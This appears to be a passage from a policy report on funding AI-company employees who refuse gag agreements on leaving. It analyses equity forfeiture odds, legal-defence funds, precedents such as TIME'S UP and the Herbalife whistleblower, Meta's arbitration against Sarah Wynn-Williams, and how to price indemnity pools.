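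SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect people who report something, so they do not cover someone who only refuses to sign a gag agreement and has no particular disclosure in mind. That person must rely on contract law, wage law or *McLaren Macomb*.

### Estimating the odds in one case

In a hypothetical case, a researcher lives and works in San Francisco, supervises nobody, and holds vested partnership units worth $1 million. The grant requires "a general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving, doesn't define the phrase, and has a Delaware choice-of-law clause. The exit document adds a lifelong non-disparagement promise, for which the company offers nothing new in return. The researcher resigns, refuses to sign it, and delivers a plain release of legal claims on day 30. The company cancels the units.

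To keep the worker's equity cancelled, the company must first persuade a judge or arbitrator that the terms of the grant required the worker to sign the gag agreement. The ordinary meaning of those terms favours the worker, as does the rule that unclear wording is read against the party that drafted it. But the company can point to its discretion over the form of the release. A 25 per cent chance that the company succeeds on this point seems a reasonable estimate.

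If it succeeds, the outcome depends on which state's law applies. Section 925 gives the researcher a good argument for California law, but a partnership agreement is not clearly a condition of employment, so suppose the chance of California law is 60 per cent. The forfeiture might survive 35 per cent of the time under California law, mainly because a tribunal could decide that the units are not wages, and 75 per cent of the time under Delaware law. It might fail under Delaware law because of its lifelong duration, the rules on unlawful gags, or the researcher's rights under federal labour law.

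The chance of surviving this stage is therefore 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 51 per cent. The company has a 25 per cent chance of getting that far, so its overall chance of keeping the units cancelled is about 13 per cent. These figures are judgements, not frequencies from decided cases. A lawyer who put the chance of getting past the wording at 10 per cent instead of 25 would get 5 per cent overall, and one who put it at 40 per cent would get 20.

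The wording of the grant affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If the grant had expressly required a non-disparagement promise, the company's chance of winning on that point might be 95 per cent, and its overall chance would rise to 48 per cent. If the researcher's own lawyer had also negotiated the grant, section 925 would no longer help the researcher, Delaware law would be certain to apply, and the company's overall chance would reach 71 per cent. Under the original grant, if the researcher had let the 60 days pass without delivering any release, the company could also rely on the missed deadline. If that raised its chance of winning on the grant from 25 to 55 per cent, its overall chance would be about 28 per cent.

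At 13 per cent, the expected loss on $1 million of units is $130,000, before legal fees and the cost of waiting. That figure covers cancellation only. If the company doesn't cancel the units but excludes the researcher from its tender offers, the researcher's case is weaker, because the papers gave the company discretion over who may sell. The researcher would have to prove that the company used this discretion in bad faith, and the best evidence would usually be in the company's files.

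## Paying for lawyers: legal-defence funds

Paying for a lawyer costs less than repaying lost equity when the company's case is weak. In the example of the San Francisco researcher, the company had about a 13 per cent chance of upholding its cancellation of $1 million of units. A legal-defence fund that spent $200,000 on each such case would spend about $230,000 for every $1 million that workers recovered, whereas a replacement grant would cost the full $1 million. The saving shrinks when the contract is stricter. When the grant expressly required a non-disparagement promise and the researcher's own lawyer had negotiated it, the company's chance rose to 71 per cent, and each win would cost the fund about $690,000.

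The AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, last updated in November 2025, lists three funds that offer AI insiders help with legal costs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York charity that brings and supports lawsuits, set up one of them solely for AI. Psst, founded in 2024, serves the technology industry, and The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in several industries since 2017. None of the three funds includes lost equity in its list of reimbursable costs.

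### From first contact to grant

To apply, a worker first sends a message from a private device and account. LASST asks only for a very general description of the situation, contact details and times for a call, with nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality. The Signals Network asks for a short timeline, the kind of help the worker needs and what they hope to achieve. Psst asks for more detail, which the worker enters on an encrypted website called the Safe. AIWI's *Psst.org* page says that only Psst's lawyers can decrypt these requests. All three allow an anonymous first consultation.

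Workers can also store information in Psst's Safe and ask Psst to notify them if someone else makes a similar or related deposit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This suits an employee who has seen one worrying thing and doubts that it is enough. A departing worker with seven days to sign an exit agreement is better off requesting an immediate consultation.

The worker then talks to a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege covers this conversation at all three organisations, so a court cannot normally make either person reveal what they said. In practice, the worker's anonymity is limited because they will have to name the employer fairly early, so the lawyer can check that the company isn't already a client.

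Privilege doesn't automatically extend to the people who decide on grants. If a worker forwards a lawyer's memo to a fund's committee, the company may later argue that the worker has given up the privilege. This risk is a good reason to follow AIWI's advice that workers who already have a lawyer let the lawyer approach the fund.

Each fund decides case by case and sets the amount. LASST does not ask whistleblowers to prove financial need, but it does consider need when a supporter, such as a journalist or relative, applies. The Signals Network considers an applicant's assets and other funding. That could exclude an AI researcher whose units are worth $2 million on paper but who cannot sell them to pay a lawyer. Funds that consider assets should count only what the applicant can turn into cash.

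All three funds describe the people they help as whistleblowers, and a worker who refuses a gag agreement may not be one. Kokotajlo, for example, refused before he knew what he wanted to say. LASST's terms include legal advice before a disclosure, so a worker who is considering speaking out would probably qualify for help with exit papers, but someone who refuses on principle and has nothing to report might not. A new fund could remove the doubt by listing review of gag agreements as an eligible cost.

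The worker also needs a lawyer with the right experience. Psst relies mainly on its own network and pays outside lawyers only to a limited extent. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that Psst had five employees and that its network worked for free or for a share of any winnings. LASST and The Signals Network both pay outside lawyers, which may work better for a dispute over partnership units and Delaware law, because few whistleblower lawyers handle those. Applicants to The Signals Network must have a lawyer by the time they formally apply, but not when they first get in touch.

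LASST prefers to pay after the worker has incurred a cost, though it can pay earlier if circumstances require. This could be a problem for a worker whose lawyer wants a deposit before starting. The Signals Network prefers to fund costs in advance and processes applications in one to two days, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. A worker facing OpenAI's old one-week deadline could have had an application processed there with most of the week left.

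A fund that turns a case down or can pay only part of the cost can refer the worker elsewhere if the worker consents. LASST might pay the lawyer while another fund pays the worker's rent. AIWI suggests approaching one fund at a time, unless the matter is urgent, so that fewer people know about the case.

### How the three funds differ

The table sets out the terms that AIWI lists.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
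|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | AI insiders, including contractors, and their supporters | Current and former technology insiders | Anyone with a public-interest case in technology, AI, health care, finance, the environment or government |
| Countries | United States legal matters only | Global | Global |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Court costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs | No | Yes, during proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
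| Security and mental health | No | Yes | Yes |
| Career help | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lost equity | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The description of Psst as "global" needs checking, because AIWI's *Psst* entry in a separate directory listed its jurisdictions as the United States and Britain in August 2025. Psst may have expanded since, or it may accept requests from anywhere and refer some to local lawyers. Either description covers a Google DeepMind employee in London, but that employee cannot use LASST for a British case.

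It is unclear whether LASST's fund still operates. AIWI's *LASST* page presented it as open in July 2026, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified on 3 April 2026, lists the fund as "Inactive" without explanation. LASST itself was active on 13 March, when its president, Tyler Whitmer, gave a talk at Harvard, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

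In November 2026, a LASST fundraising page described its advocacy, court briefs and research but did not mention the whistleblower fund. This omission is weak evidence about the fund because the page is probably out of date. It describes OpenAI's corporate restructuring as unfinished, but OpenAI completed it in October 2025. AIWI's page may be just as out of date, and a one-word label in a directory may be a mistake.

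The charity is therefore active, but it is unclear from either page whether its fund accepts new cases. An insider loses little by asking, and should contact one of the other funds at the same time if a deadline is close. A donor deciding whether the field needs another fund should treat LASST's fund as closed until its staff confirm otherwise.

### What a case costs

AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. To support this range, it gives only the title of a news article, FEDweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*. The article includes the lower number but not the higher one. The lower number comes from one Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) employee, who recalled having "spent $20,000 in legal fees and lost my home".

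FEDweek was summarising *Whistleblowers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed 21 VA whistleblowers who had settled their cases, and warned that the results did not apply to whistleblowers in general. It also found that VA settlements had paid workers between $1,800 and $525,000, but those sums do not measure what their lawyers charged. The low end of AIWI's range therefore comes from one person's memory, and the high end has no identifiable source.

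The range of $20,000 to $200,000 may still be realistic for part of a case. If a San Francisco employment lawyer charges $800 an hour, $20,000 buys 25 hours, enough to read the contracts, advise the worker and write to the company. $200,000 buys 250 hours, and a fully contested lawsuit or arbitration over $1 million of equity could easily take more. Small funds run out quickly at these prices. *DEFIANCE.org Defends Whistleblowers Against Trump* announces a commitment of "tens of thousands of dollars" to defence grants for government workers, which might cover advice for several people or part of one lawsuit. A new fund should get quotes from several firms for each stage of a case before it sets a budget.

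Workers also need money to live on while their cases are decided. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, closed 3,001 VA whistleblower cases between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and GAO found that 196 of them, or 6.5 per cent, ended with an action that could benefit the worker. The median length of those cases was 399 days. The success rate is a poor guide to AI workers' chances, because most of the VA allegations failed for lack of evidence, whereas a dispute over a gag agreement depends mainly on documents that both sides have. The delay is more relevant, because a worker who wins after 13 months has had to pay 13 months of rent, which a fund limited to legal costs doesn't cover.

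AIWI studied six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies and found that half had known legal support, which it considers a probable undercount. Winning a case doesn't necessarily restore a worker's finances. One of the six, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety concerns at Tesla and won both legal cases he brought. He received about £10,000 and was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

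Some workers can find a lawyer without a fund, because lawyers often take strong claims for a share of the winnings, commonly about a third. If a claim is for $1 million of units and has an 87 per cent chance of success, a one-third share is worth $290,000 to the lawyer on average, more than the $200,000 of work involved. But the winnings would be units, not cash, so the lawyer might wait years to be paid. A fund could lend the fee and recover it later. A fund is also needed for small holdings and for advice before signing, when there are no winnings to share.

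Under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government, a whistleblower receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and the lawyer takes an agreed part of that reward. AIWI's account of these arrangements mistakenly describes the full 15 to 30 per cent as the lawyer's fee, which could mislead applicants. A dispute over a gag agreement normally produces no such recovery.

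A company that loses in court sometimes has to pay the worker's legal fees. If vested units count as wages, section 218.5 of California's Labor Code lets a worker who wins a claim for them recover legal fees, and makes the worker pay the employer's fees only if the claim was in bad faith. A fund could ask recipients to return any recovered fees that it had already covered, and spend the money on the next case.

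### Funds for journalists

Journalists have faced a similar problem for decades, because a powerful opponent can silence a small newsroom with legal bills alone. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press began in 1970, when the American government was trying to make Earl Caldwell, a *New York Times* reporter, testify about the Black Panthers. It mainly provides its own lawyers, free of charge, for disputes over gathering and publishing news. In 2019 the Knight Foundation pledged $10 million for the committee to place lawyers in individual states. The committee received proposals from more than 30 states and territories, 45 in all, and initially chose five states.

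The committee's model of salaried lawyers would suit AI workers well. A few companies employ most of them and reuse the same forms, so a lawyer who has studied one OpenAI equity grant can advise the next holder in an hour or two. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, a similar charity for researchers, also employs its own lawyers, and it hired more in 2026 to meet growing demand, according to its *2026 Impact Report* (2026).

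Free lawyers could not win the dispute that led to the founding of the Reporters Committee. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), which also decided Caldwell's case, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives reporters no right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Free lawyers may also be unable to win for an AI worker whose equity grant clearly requires a gag agreement under Delaware law. In that case, a lawyer can help most by telling the worker so before the worker refuses.

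The Press Freedom Defense Fund shows what can happen when a funder is involved in the case it pays for. First Look Media, then the parent company of the news site The Intercept, created it to support journalists, small news organisations and whistleblowers facing powerful opponents because they revealed matters of public interest. In 2017 First Look backed Reality Winner, a government contractor who had leaked a classified report on Russian interference in American elections. It offered $50,000 to match public donations and paid for an additional law firm.

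The Intercept's reporters had helped investigators identify Winner by showing the government a copy of the report before publishing. The site later admitted that its handling of the report had fallen short of its own standards. Winner pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. First Look was right to help, but it also had an interest in how her lawyers portrayed The Intercept's mistakes. A fund should pay for an independent lawyer if its staff or backers may become part of the dispute, for instance because they encouraged the worker to speak.

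Media Defence, a London charity founded in 2008, pays local lawyers in many countries and has helped hundreds of journalists on a budget of a few million pounds a year. It asks whether an applicant's case arises from their journalism, whether the legal arguments have merit and whether the applicant could otherwise afford a lawyer. A fund for AI workers in several countries would also need local lawyers, because a Californian lawyer cannot advise on a British severance agreement.

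Its lawyers represented Lohé Issa Konaté, an editor in Burkina Faso whom a court had jailed for a year for defaming a prosecutor. In 2014 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that the sentence violated his freedom of expression, but he had already served it, so the ruling helped other journalists more than it helped him. An AI worker could likewise win back the right to sell units years after needing the money. A fund should therefore budget for living costs or loans while a case continues.

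### The TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund

The TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund is the closest precedent in scale and in the kind of opponent. Women in the American entertainment industry launched it in January 2018 to help people who had suffered sexual harassment at work, and it raised more than $20 million in about two months. The National Women's Law Center, an established charity, runs the fund and connects workers with lawyers who offer a free first consultation. A lawyer who takes the case can then apply to the fund for money.

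The fund gives priority to workers with low incomes and to those who face retaliation, and it has supported harassment complaints by McDonald's employees. It has put thousands of people in touch with lawyers and helped pay for a few hundred cases. This difference matters for the design of an AI fund, because most people who asked for help needed a conversation with a lawyer and far fewer needed a grant. When the centre analysed more than 3,300 requests in 2020, over seven in ten of those who reported workplace harassment also reported retaliation.

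In early 2020 the fund declined to pay for help for Tara Reade, a former Senate aide who had accused Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, of sexual assault, which he denied. The National Women's Law Center said that supporting a case against a candidate could endanger its charitable status. But a senior adviser to Biden's campaign led the public relations firm that worked for the fund, so the refusal looked suspect even if tax law fully explained it. A fund for AI workers could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing its exclusions in advance and by barring people with ties to an AI company from decisions about that company's staff.

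A separate advocacy group that shared the TIME'S UP name later collapsed. In August 2021 an official investigation of New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, found that the group's chair, Roberta Kaplan, had reviewed a draft letter attacking one of his accusers. Kaplan, who had also co-founded the legal fund, resigned, and the group's chief executive followed. In 2023 the group announced that it would close and give its remaining money to the legal fund. The fund survived largely because another institution held its money and chose its cases.

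### Who controls the case

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with some changes, forbid lawyers to let a fund that pays them influence their work. Rule 1.8(f) lets a lawyer take payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement or relationship with the client, and the lawyer keeps the client's information confidential. Rule 5.4(c) also forbids a lawyer to let the payer "direct or regulate the lawyer's professional judgment".

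The fund can still choose which cases to support, set a budget and stop paying under terms the worker accepted at the start. It cannot make the lawyer file a claim for publicity or keep a lawsuit going as a test case. It has no right to see the lawyer's advice, and even detailed invoices can reveal strategy. A sensible grant agreement would require only the total spent and the stage the case has reached, unless the worker agrees to share more.

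These rules bind lawyers, not donors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a payer has complied. The investor Peter Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on lawsuits against the news site Gawker, including one by the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered, which made more sense for a backer who wanted to bankrupt the company than for a client who mainly wanted money. No court found that Thiel had directed the lawyers. An AI company would raise the same suspicion about a secret backer, particularly one invested in a competitor.

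Rule 1.8(e) also affects funds that pay living costs, because it generally stops lawyers from giving financial help to clients they represent in litigation, apart from court costs and the expenses of the case. It has an exception for modest gifts to very poor clients, but few AI researchers would qualify. An organisation whose own lawyers represent a worker in litigation should therefore let a separate charity pay the worker's living costs, or at least get an ethics opinion before paying them itself.

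The hardest conflict comes when the company offers to settle. Suppose a fund has spent $150,000 on a researcher's claim, and the company offers to restore all $1 million of units if the researcher promises never to criticise it. The donors gave their money to defeat such promises. But under Rule 1.2(a) the client decides whether to settle, so the lawyer must tell the researcher about the offer and follow the researcher's decision. A clause requiring the researcher to repay the $150,000 after accepting might not protect the fund, because the lawyer would have to consider whether the threat of repayment interferes with the client's choice. Donors who cannot accept that some of the cases they fund will end in a signed gag agreement should not finance litigation.

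## Promising in advance to cover losses: indemnity pools

A lawyer can improve a worker's chance of keeping their equity, but somebody still has to bear the loss if the case fails. An indemnity pool promises its members in advance that it will cover such losses, up to a stated amount.

A binding promise to cover losses lowers the cost of refusing a gag agreement while the worker can still choose. A replacement grant can cover the same loss, but the worker hears about it only after deciding. The proposal to repay Kokotajlo came too late to influence him. Workers who left later might have hoped for similar help, but they could not count on donors to provide it.

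Such a promise can be worth more to a worker than it costs on average. The San Francisco researcher with $1 million of vested units faced about a 13 per cent chance of losing them, which is an average loss of $130,000. Suppose the researcher has another $350,000 in savings and cares about proportional changes in wealth, as economists often assume. With wealth in millions of dollars, the risky position is then as good as a guaranteed wealth of W, where ln W = 0.87 ln 1.35 + 0.13 ln 0.35. That gives W = 1.133, so the researcher would pay up to $217,000 to remove the risk. Few people could raise that much cash while they can't sell their units, so donors would probably have to pay part of it.

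The promise is also a liability for the pool. A fund that makes grants can stop when its money runs out, whereas a pool that has promised $300,000 to each of 200 people could in principle owe $60 million. The pool therefore has to hold reserves even in years when nobody makes a claim.

Being covered also encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, which insurers call moral hazard. The pool is meant to encourage one of those risks, refusing a gag agreement. But fully covered members may neglect easy precautions, such as delivering a plain release of claims on time.

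### What the promise has to specify

The table gives example terms for a pool that covers people who decline to sign a gag agreement.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Covered event | The company cancels a member's vested equity, or shuts the member out of a tender offer open to other former staff, after the member declines a gag agreement |
| Cap | $300,000 for each member, and $3 million a year for all members at one company |
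| Worker's own share | 10 per cent of the loss |
| Exclusions | Unvested equity, falls in the share price, crimes, disclosure of trade secrets, and disputes that began before the member joined |
| Proof of loss | The grant papers, the company's notice, the last tender offer price, and evidence that the member delivered a plain release |
| Time limit | The member joined at least 90 days before refusing, the loss happens within two years of leaving, and the claim follows within 90 days |

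Exclusion from a tender offer is the hardest event to cover. The company doesn't have to give a reason, so the example clause depends only on whether other former staff could sell. The member also still owns the units, which may be worth something later. A loan secured on the units would match the loss better than a payment of their full price, and would still work if the company reversed its decision, as OpenAI did.

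For people with large holdings, the cap matters more than the worker's own share of the loss. Someone who loses $1 million would receive $300,000 and bear the other $700,000. To change that person's decision, the pool could make members bear the first $50,000 of any loss and use the savings to raise the cap. The waiting period also shuts out workers who hear of the pool during the week they have to sign. They have to turn to a legal-defence fund or hope for a grant.

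### Pershing Square and the Herbalife whistleblower

The closest precedent for a promise to cover lost pay came from an investor who expected to profit from the disclosure. Bill Ackman's hedge fund, Pershing Square, had bet more than $1 billion that shares of Herbalife, which sells weight-loss shakes through a network of distributors, would fall because the business was a pyramid scheme. Giovanni Bohorquez, a former Herbalife executive, feared that speaking out would make it hard to find work. Pershing Square agreed to pay him as much as $3.6 million if he lost his job, according to Herbst-Bayliss in *Ackman to pay Herbalife whistleblowers' legal fees, not lost pay*. It promised other whistleblowers that it would cover only their legal fees and damages.

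Pershing Square said in a public statement that the promise covered Bohorquez's losses, including lost wages, if he lost his job in connection with his whistleblowing. The promise required him to testify truthfully at all times and limited how long his lost wages would be covered.

It was unclear whether the agreement covered Bohorquez's job loss. He had left Herbalife in 2011 and was working for a chain of laundromats. Hedge Fund Alpha recounts that he said he lost that job because of the stress of being a whistleblower, and that he began collecting $20,000 a month after his wife lost her job too. Nobody had dismissed him in retaliation, and a less willing payer could have argued that the agreement didn't cover stress. ABC News reported payments of $80,000 at that point. At $20,000 a month, they would have taken 15 years to reach $3.6 million.

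Bohorquez damaged his credibility by first denying to ABC News that Ackman was paying him. His lawyer admitted telling the network about the litigation cover but not the other terms. A pool can reduce this risk by publishing its standard terms and leaving members free to disclose that they have cover. It should also base payment only on the loss, never on what a witness says.

The Federal Trade Commission forced Herbalife to change its business practices, as Institutional Investor noted, but the share price rose and Ackman, who had paid for the evidence, lost money. By February 2018 he had given up almost the whole bet, Bloomberg (2018) reported. A worker who relies on such a backer needs the promised money set aside in advance, because the backer may lose interest if the bet fails.

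### Musk's offer, strike funds and media insurers

Elon Musk made a much broader promise in August 2023. He posted on X, the social network he owns, that the company would pay, with "no limit", the legal bills of anyone whose employer had treated them unfairly for posting or liking something there. He did not define unfair treatment, give a deadline or say who would judge claims.

The best-known beneficiary was the actor Gina Carano, whom Lucasfilm had dropped from *The Mandalorian* in February 2021 after her social media posts. X paid for her 2024 lawsuit against Lucasfilm and its owner, Disney. The parties settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms. Carano had lost her role two and a half years before Musk's offer, so for her it worked as a grant after the fact. X also promised to help a Canadian doctor, Kulvinder Kaur Gill, pay about C$300,000 in legal costs after she lost a defamation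 suit she had brought against critics. No employer had punished Gill for a post, so X went beyond its offer. Such generosity helps the people who receive it, but a worker deciding whether to speak could not have predicted it.

Strike funds are far more predictable. When the United Auto Workers (UAW) struck Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in September 2023, its fund held about $825 million and paid each striker $500 a week. A production worker on the top rate earned about $1,280 for a 40-hour week, so strike pay replaced roughly 39 per cent of lost wages. If all of the roughly 146,000 members at the three companies had stopped work at once, the fund would have paid out $73 million a week and lasted about 11 weeks. The union struck only selected plants, and after six weeks it had agreements that raised general wages by 25 per cent over four and a half years.

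A strike fund limits moral hazard because the union decides when to strike, so no member can trigger payments alone. An indemnity pool cannot hold a vote whenever a researcher resigns, but it could keep payments low, as strike funds do. A pool that promised a departing worker $8,000 a month for a year would owe that worker at most $96,000, and could cover three people with the money needed for one $300,000 claim.

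Media liability insurance covers publishers and journalists against claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The publisher normally pays the first part of each claim, the insurer pays the rest up to a limit, and the policy excludes deliberate wrongdoing. The businessman Frank VanderSloot sued the American magazine *Mother Jones* over an article about his political donations and activities. The magazine won in 2015, but the defence had cost it and its insurer at least $2.5 million, of which the magazine paid about $650,000. The publisher's share can be much larger when a claim exceeds the policy's limit. Disney recorded a charge of $177 million in 2017, on top of what its insurers paid, after its subsidiary ABC settled a meat producer's defamation suit.

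These policies are a poor substitute for a pool, because they commonly exclude breach of a contract the insured signed. Truth also defeats a defamation claim, so an insurer can reduce its risk by having lawyers check the facts before publication. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even true criticism, so checking the facts does not prevent a breach.

### What Meta is demanding from Sarah Wynn-Williams

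Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows how much a pool might have to pay for a member who breaks a signed gag agreement. Facebook, now Meta, dismissed her as a director of global public policy in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's leaders of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government.

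Meta went to arbitration days before the book's publication. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that on 12 March 2025 an emergency arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it, finding that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". She did not take part in the hearing, and says Meta had sent notice to a defunct email address. The order also forbids her to make critical statements about Meta, whether or not she believes them, according to *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she filed in a California federal court in June 2026. The arbitrator did not stop her publisher, Macmillan, because it had not signed the severance agreement.

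The widely repeated figure of $50,000 per breach is Meta's demand. Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order, as reported in Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*. But according to the complaint, Meta wants $50,000 for each violation of the severance agreement, as damages fixed in advance, and another $1,500 for each alleged violation of the arbitrator's order. The table lists what a pool might owe if it had promised to cover everything.

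| Possible cost | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for breaking the agreement | $50,000 per violation | Meta demands it |
| Sanctions for breaking the order | $1,500 per violation | Arbitrator put off a decision |
| Meta's lawyers' fees on the sanctions request | Not stated | Arbitrator put off a decision |
| Earnings from the book and events linked to violations | Not stated | Meta demands it |
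| Compensatory and punitive damages | Not stated | Meta demands it |
| Her own lawyers | Not public | Still growing |

The total depends on how the arbitrator counts violations. If the whole book counts as one violation, the total is $50,000. If each critical passage counts, 20 passages would bring it to $1 million and 100 would bring it to $5 million. If her lawyers also worked 1,500 hours at $800 an hour, her defence would cost another $1.2 million, and a pool with a $300,000 cap would have paid for only the first 375 hours.

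Caution may not keep a member's costs down. Wynn-Williams alleges that Meta sent representatives to her talks on subjects such as artificial intelligence and sought sanctions over them, although she had mentioned neither the company nor her book. In April 2026 the arbitrator now handling the case said she had probably broken the order if she appeared at an event where she should have known the book would be on sale. The next month she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta asked for more sanctions, noting that the other panellists were its critics. These are her allegations, but they quote or describe filings that Meta can dispute. A pool that paid only for proven breaches would not have helped her during these disputes.

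In a statement reported in *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta, by contrast, called the book "divorced from reality" and said she was using the courts to sell it after accepting a large severance payment. The company put that payment at $780,000 in a court hearing in August 2026, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She replies that she signed under duress, because if she had refused she would have lost her health cover while seriously ill, and a chance to reclaim more than $300,000 she had spent on the company's business.

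A pool has to decide how to treat such payments. If it covered all the damages, a member could keep $780,000 paid partly for silence, speak anyway, and leave donors to pay the damages. Subtracting the severance payment from any claim would prevent this, but a member who had already spent the money on medical care would have to find that amount themselves.

The arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described the gag as still in force and mentioned no award of damages. In a recent essay quoted in the article, Wynn-Williams wrote that she might yet be "ultimately crushed and bankrupted". A pool that had covered her from the start would therefore have paid lawyers for 21 months without knowing its final liability.

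### Covering a refusal and covering a breach

Anyone who pays someone to break a contract can be liable for the resulting damage. In California, a company suing for inducing breach of contract must show that it had a valid contract with the worker, that the payer knew about it and acted to bring about a breach, and that a breach followed and caused loss. An advance promise to cover "any damages you owe for criticising your former employer" would be written evidence of much of this. The pool's cap on payouts would not limit what it owed the company.

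A worker who has not signed a gag agreement has no such contract to break. The equity grant may make signing a release a condition of keeping the units, but failing to meet a condition is different from breaking a promise. Delaware's employee choice doctrine strengthens this point, because a company that defends a forfeiture as the worker's free choice can hardly accuse the pool of inducing a breach when the worker makes that choice. The company could still claim that the pool interfered with its business relationships, but California requires an independently wrongful act for that claim, and compensating a worker for a lawful refusal is not obviously one.

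A payer who induces a breach can plead justification. In *Imperial Ice Co. v. Rossier* (1941), the California Supreme Court accepted this defence for someone protecting an interest with greater social value than the stability of the contract. Its examples included contracts whose enforcement would be "injurious to health, safety, or good morals". A charity that helped a researcher reveal a serious danger would have a respectable argument. The court also held that ordinary business competition was no justification, so if one AI company financed a pool to cover critics of another, the defence would be much weaker.

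Good motives alone may not justify persuading someone to break a contract. In *South Wales Miners' Federation v. Glamorgan Coal* (1905), Britain's House of Lords held a union liable for telling miners to stop work in breach of their contracts, although it bore the employers no ill will and wanted to protect wages. In *Brimelow v. Casson* (1924), an English judge found for defendants who had persuaded theatre owners to break contracts with a manager who paid chorus girls so little that some turned to prostitution. No court has decided whether a warning about AI would be sufficient justification.

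An indemnity pool takes less legal risk by funding a lawsuit over a gag agreement than by promising to cover the losses from breaking one. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), an investment bank had encouraged a public water agency to seek a way out of a long-term contract with an electricity company. The California Supreme Court held that urging someone to ask a court whether a contract binds them is not wrongful unless the case is baseless. A pool could therefore pay for a signer to challenge a gag agreement in court before speaking, and promise to cover damages only for the narrow class of disclosures that a statute already protects.

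Some states limit the financing of other people's lawsuits. The doctrine of maintenance forbids outsiders from stirring up or supporting a case in which they have no proper interest, and champerty is maintenance in return for a share of the winnings. California never adopted these rules, but Delaware still recognises them. A pool faces little risk from them if it takes no share of the winnings and leaves the worker in control of the case. The Supreme Court also ruled in *NAACP v. Button* (1963) that the Constitution protects a non-profit organisation's use of lawsuits to pursue a political cause.

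California law also limits promises to cover deliberate wrongs. Section 533 of the Insurance Code stops insurers from paying for losses that the insured person caused by a "wilful act". Section 2773 of the Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows to be unlawful. Breaking a contract is not necessarily unlawful in this sense, but stealing trade secrets is. Section 2774 allows indemnity for an act already done, even a known wrong, unless it was a felony. The law therefore restricts advance promises more than later grants, although an advance promise might have changed the worker's mind.

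A pool may also count as an unlicensed insurer. California defines insurance as a contract to indemnify another person against loss from a "contingent or unknown event". A pool that takes $6,000 from members and promises them up to $300,000 fits that description fairly well, and selling insurance without authority is an offence there. Courts ask whether indemnity is the arrangement's main purpose, so a charity that gives free legal advice and occasionally promises to cover a loss has a better case that it isn't an insurer than a pool that only covers losses.

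The simplest solution is for donors to pay for a group policy from a licensed insurer, if any insurer will issue one. Another is to keep payment discretionary. In a 1979 case about the Medical Defence Union, which helps British doctors facing claims, an English judge held that it was not providing insurance because members had a right only to have their requests considered. American regulators need not agree, and a worker told that the pool "will consider" paying has much less reason to refuse a gag agreement than one with an enforceable right to payment.

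### Pricing a pool

A pool that covers only people who decline to sign a gag agreement might have 200 members, each with a 2 per cent chance in any year of a $300,000 claim. The chance would be 2 per cent if 16 per cent of members left each year, half of those refused to sign, and companies took equity from a quarter of those who refused. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's denial that it ever cancelled vested units suggests that the one-quarter figure could be far too high.

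The pool should expect four claims a year, costing $1.2 million in total, so each member's share is $6,000 before running costs. If members' losses are independent, five or more claims will arrive in about 37 per cent of years, and those years' contributions will fall short. To meet its promises in 99 years out of 100, the pool needs enough for nine claims, or $2.7 million. Donors would have to provide the first $1.5 million of that.

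Losses are unlikely to be independent, because one company can change its exit papers for everyone. If 50 members left one company in a year and it cancelled all their equity, they would claim $15 million. The $3 million limit for each company would keep the pool solvent, but each member would receive $60,000 instead of $300,000. Members need to know about that limit when they join, because many of them would be relying on the promise in a mass departure.

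People who expect trouble are the most likely to join, which insurers call adverse selection. Suppose 100 members are ordinary employees with a 2 per cent chance of a claim, and the other 100 have mostly decided to leave and have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance rises to 6 per cent, the 12 expected claims would cost $3.6 million a year, and the pool would have to charge each member $18,000 to cover them. If it kept charging $6,000, it would lose $2.4 million a year.

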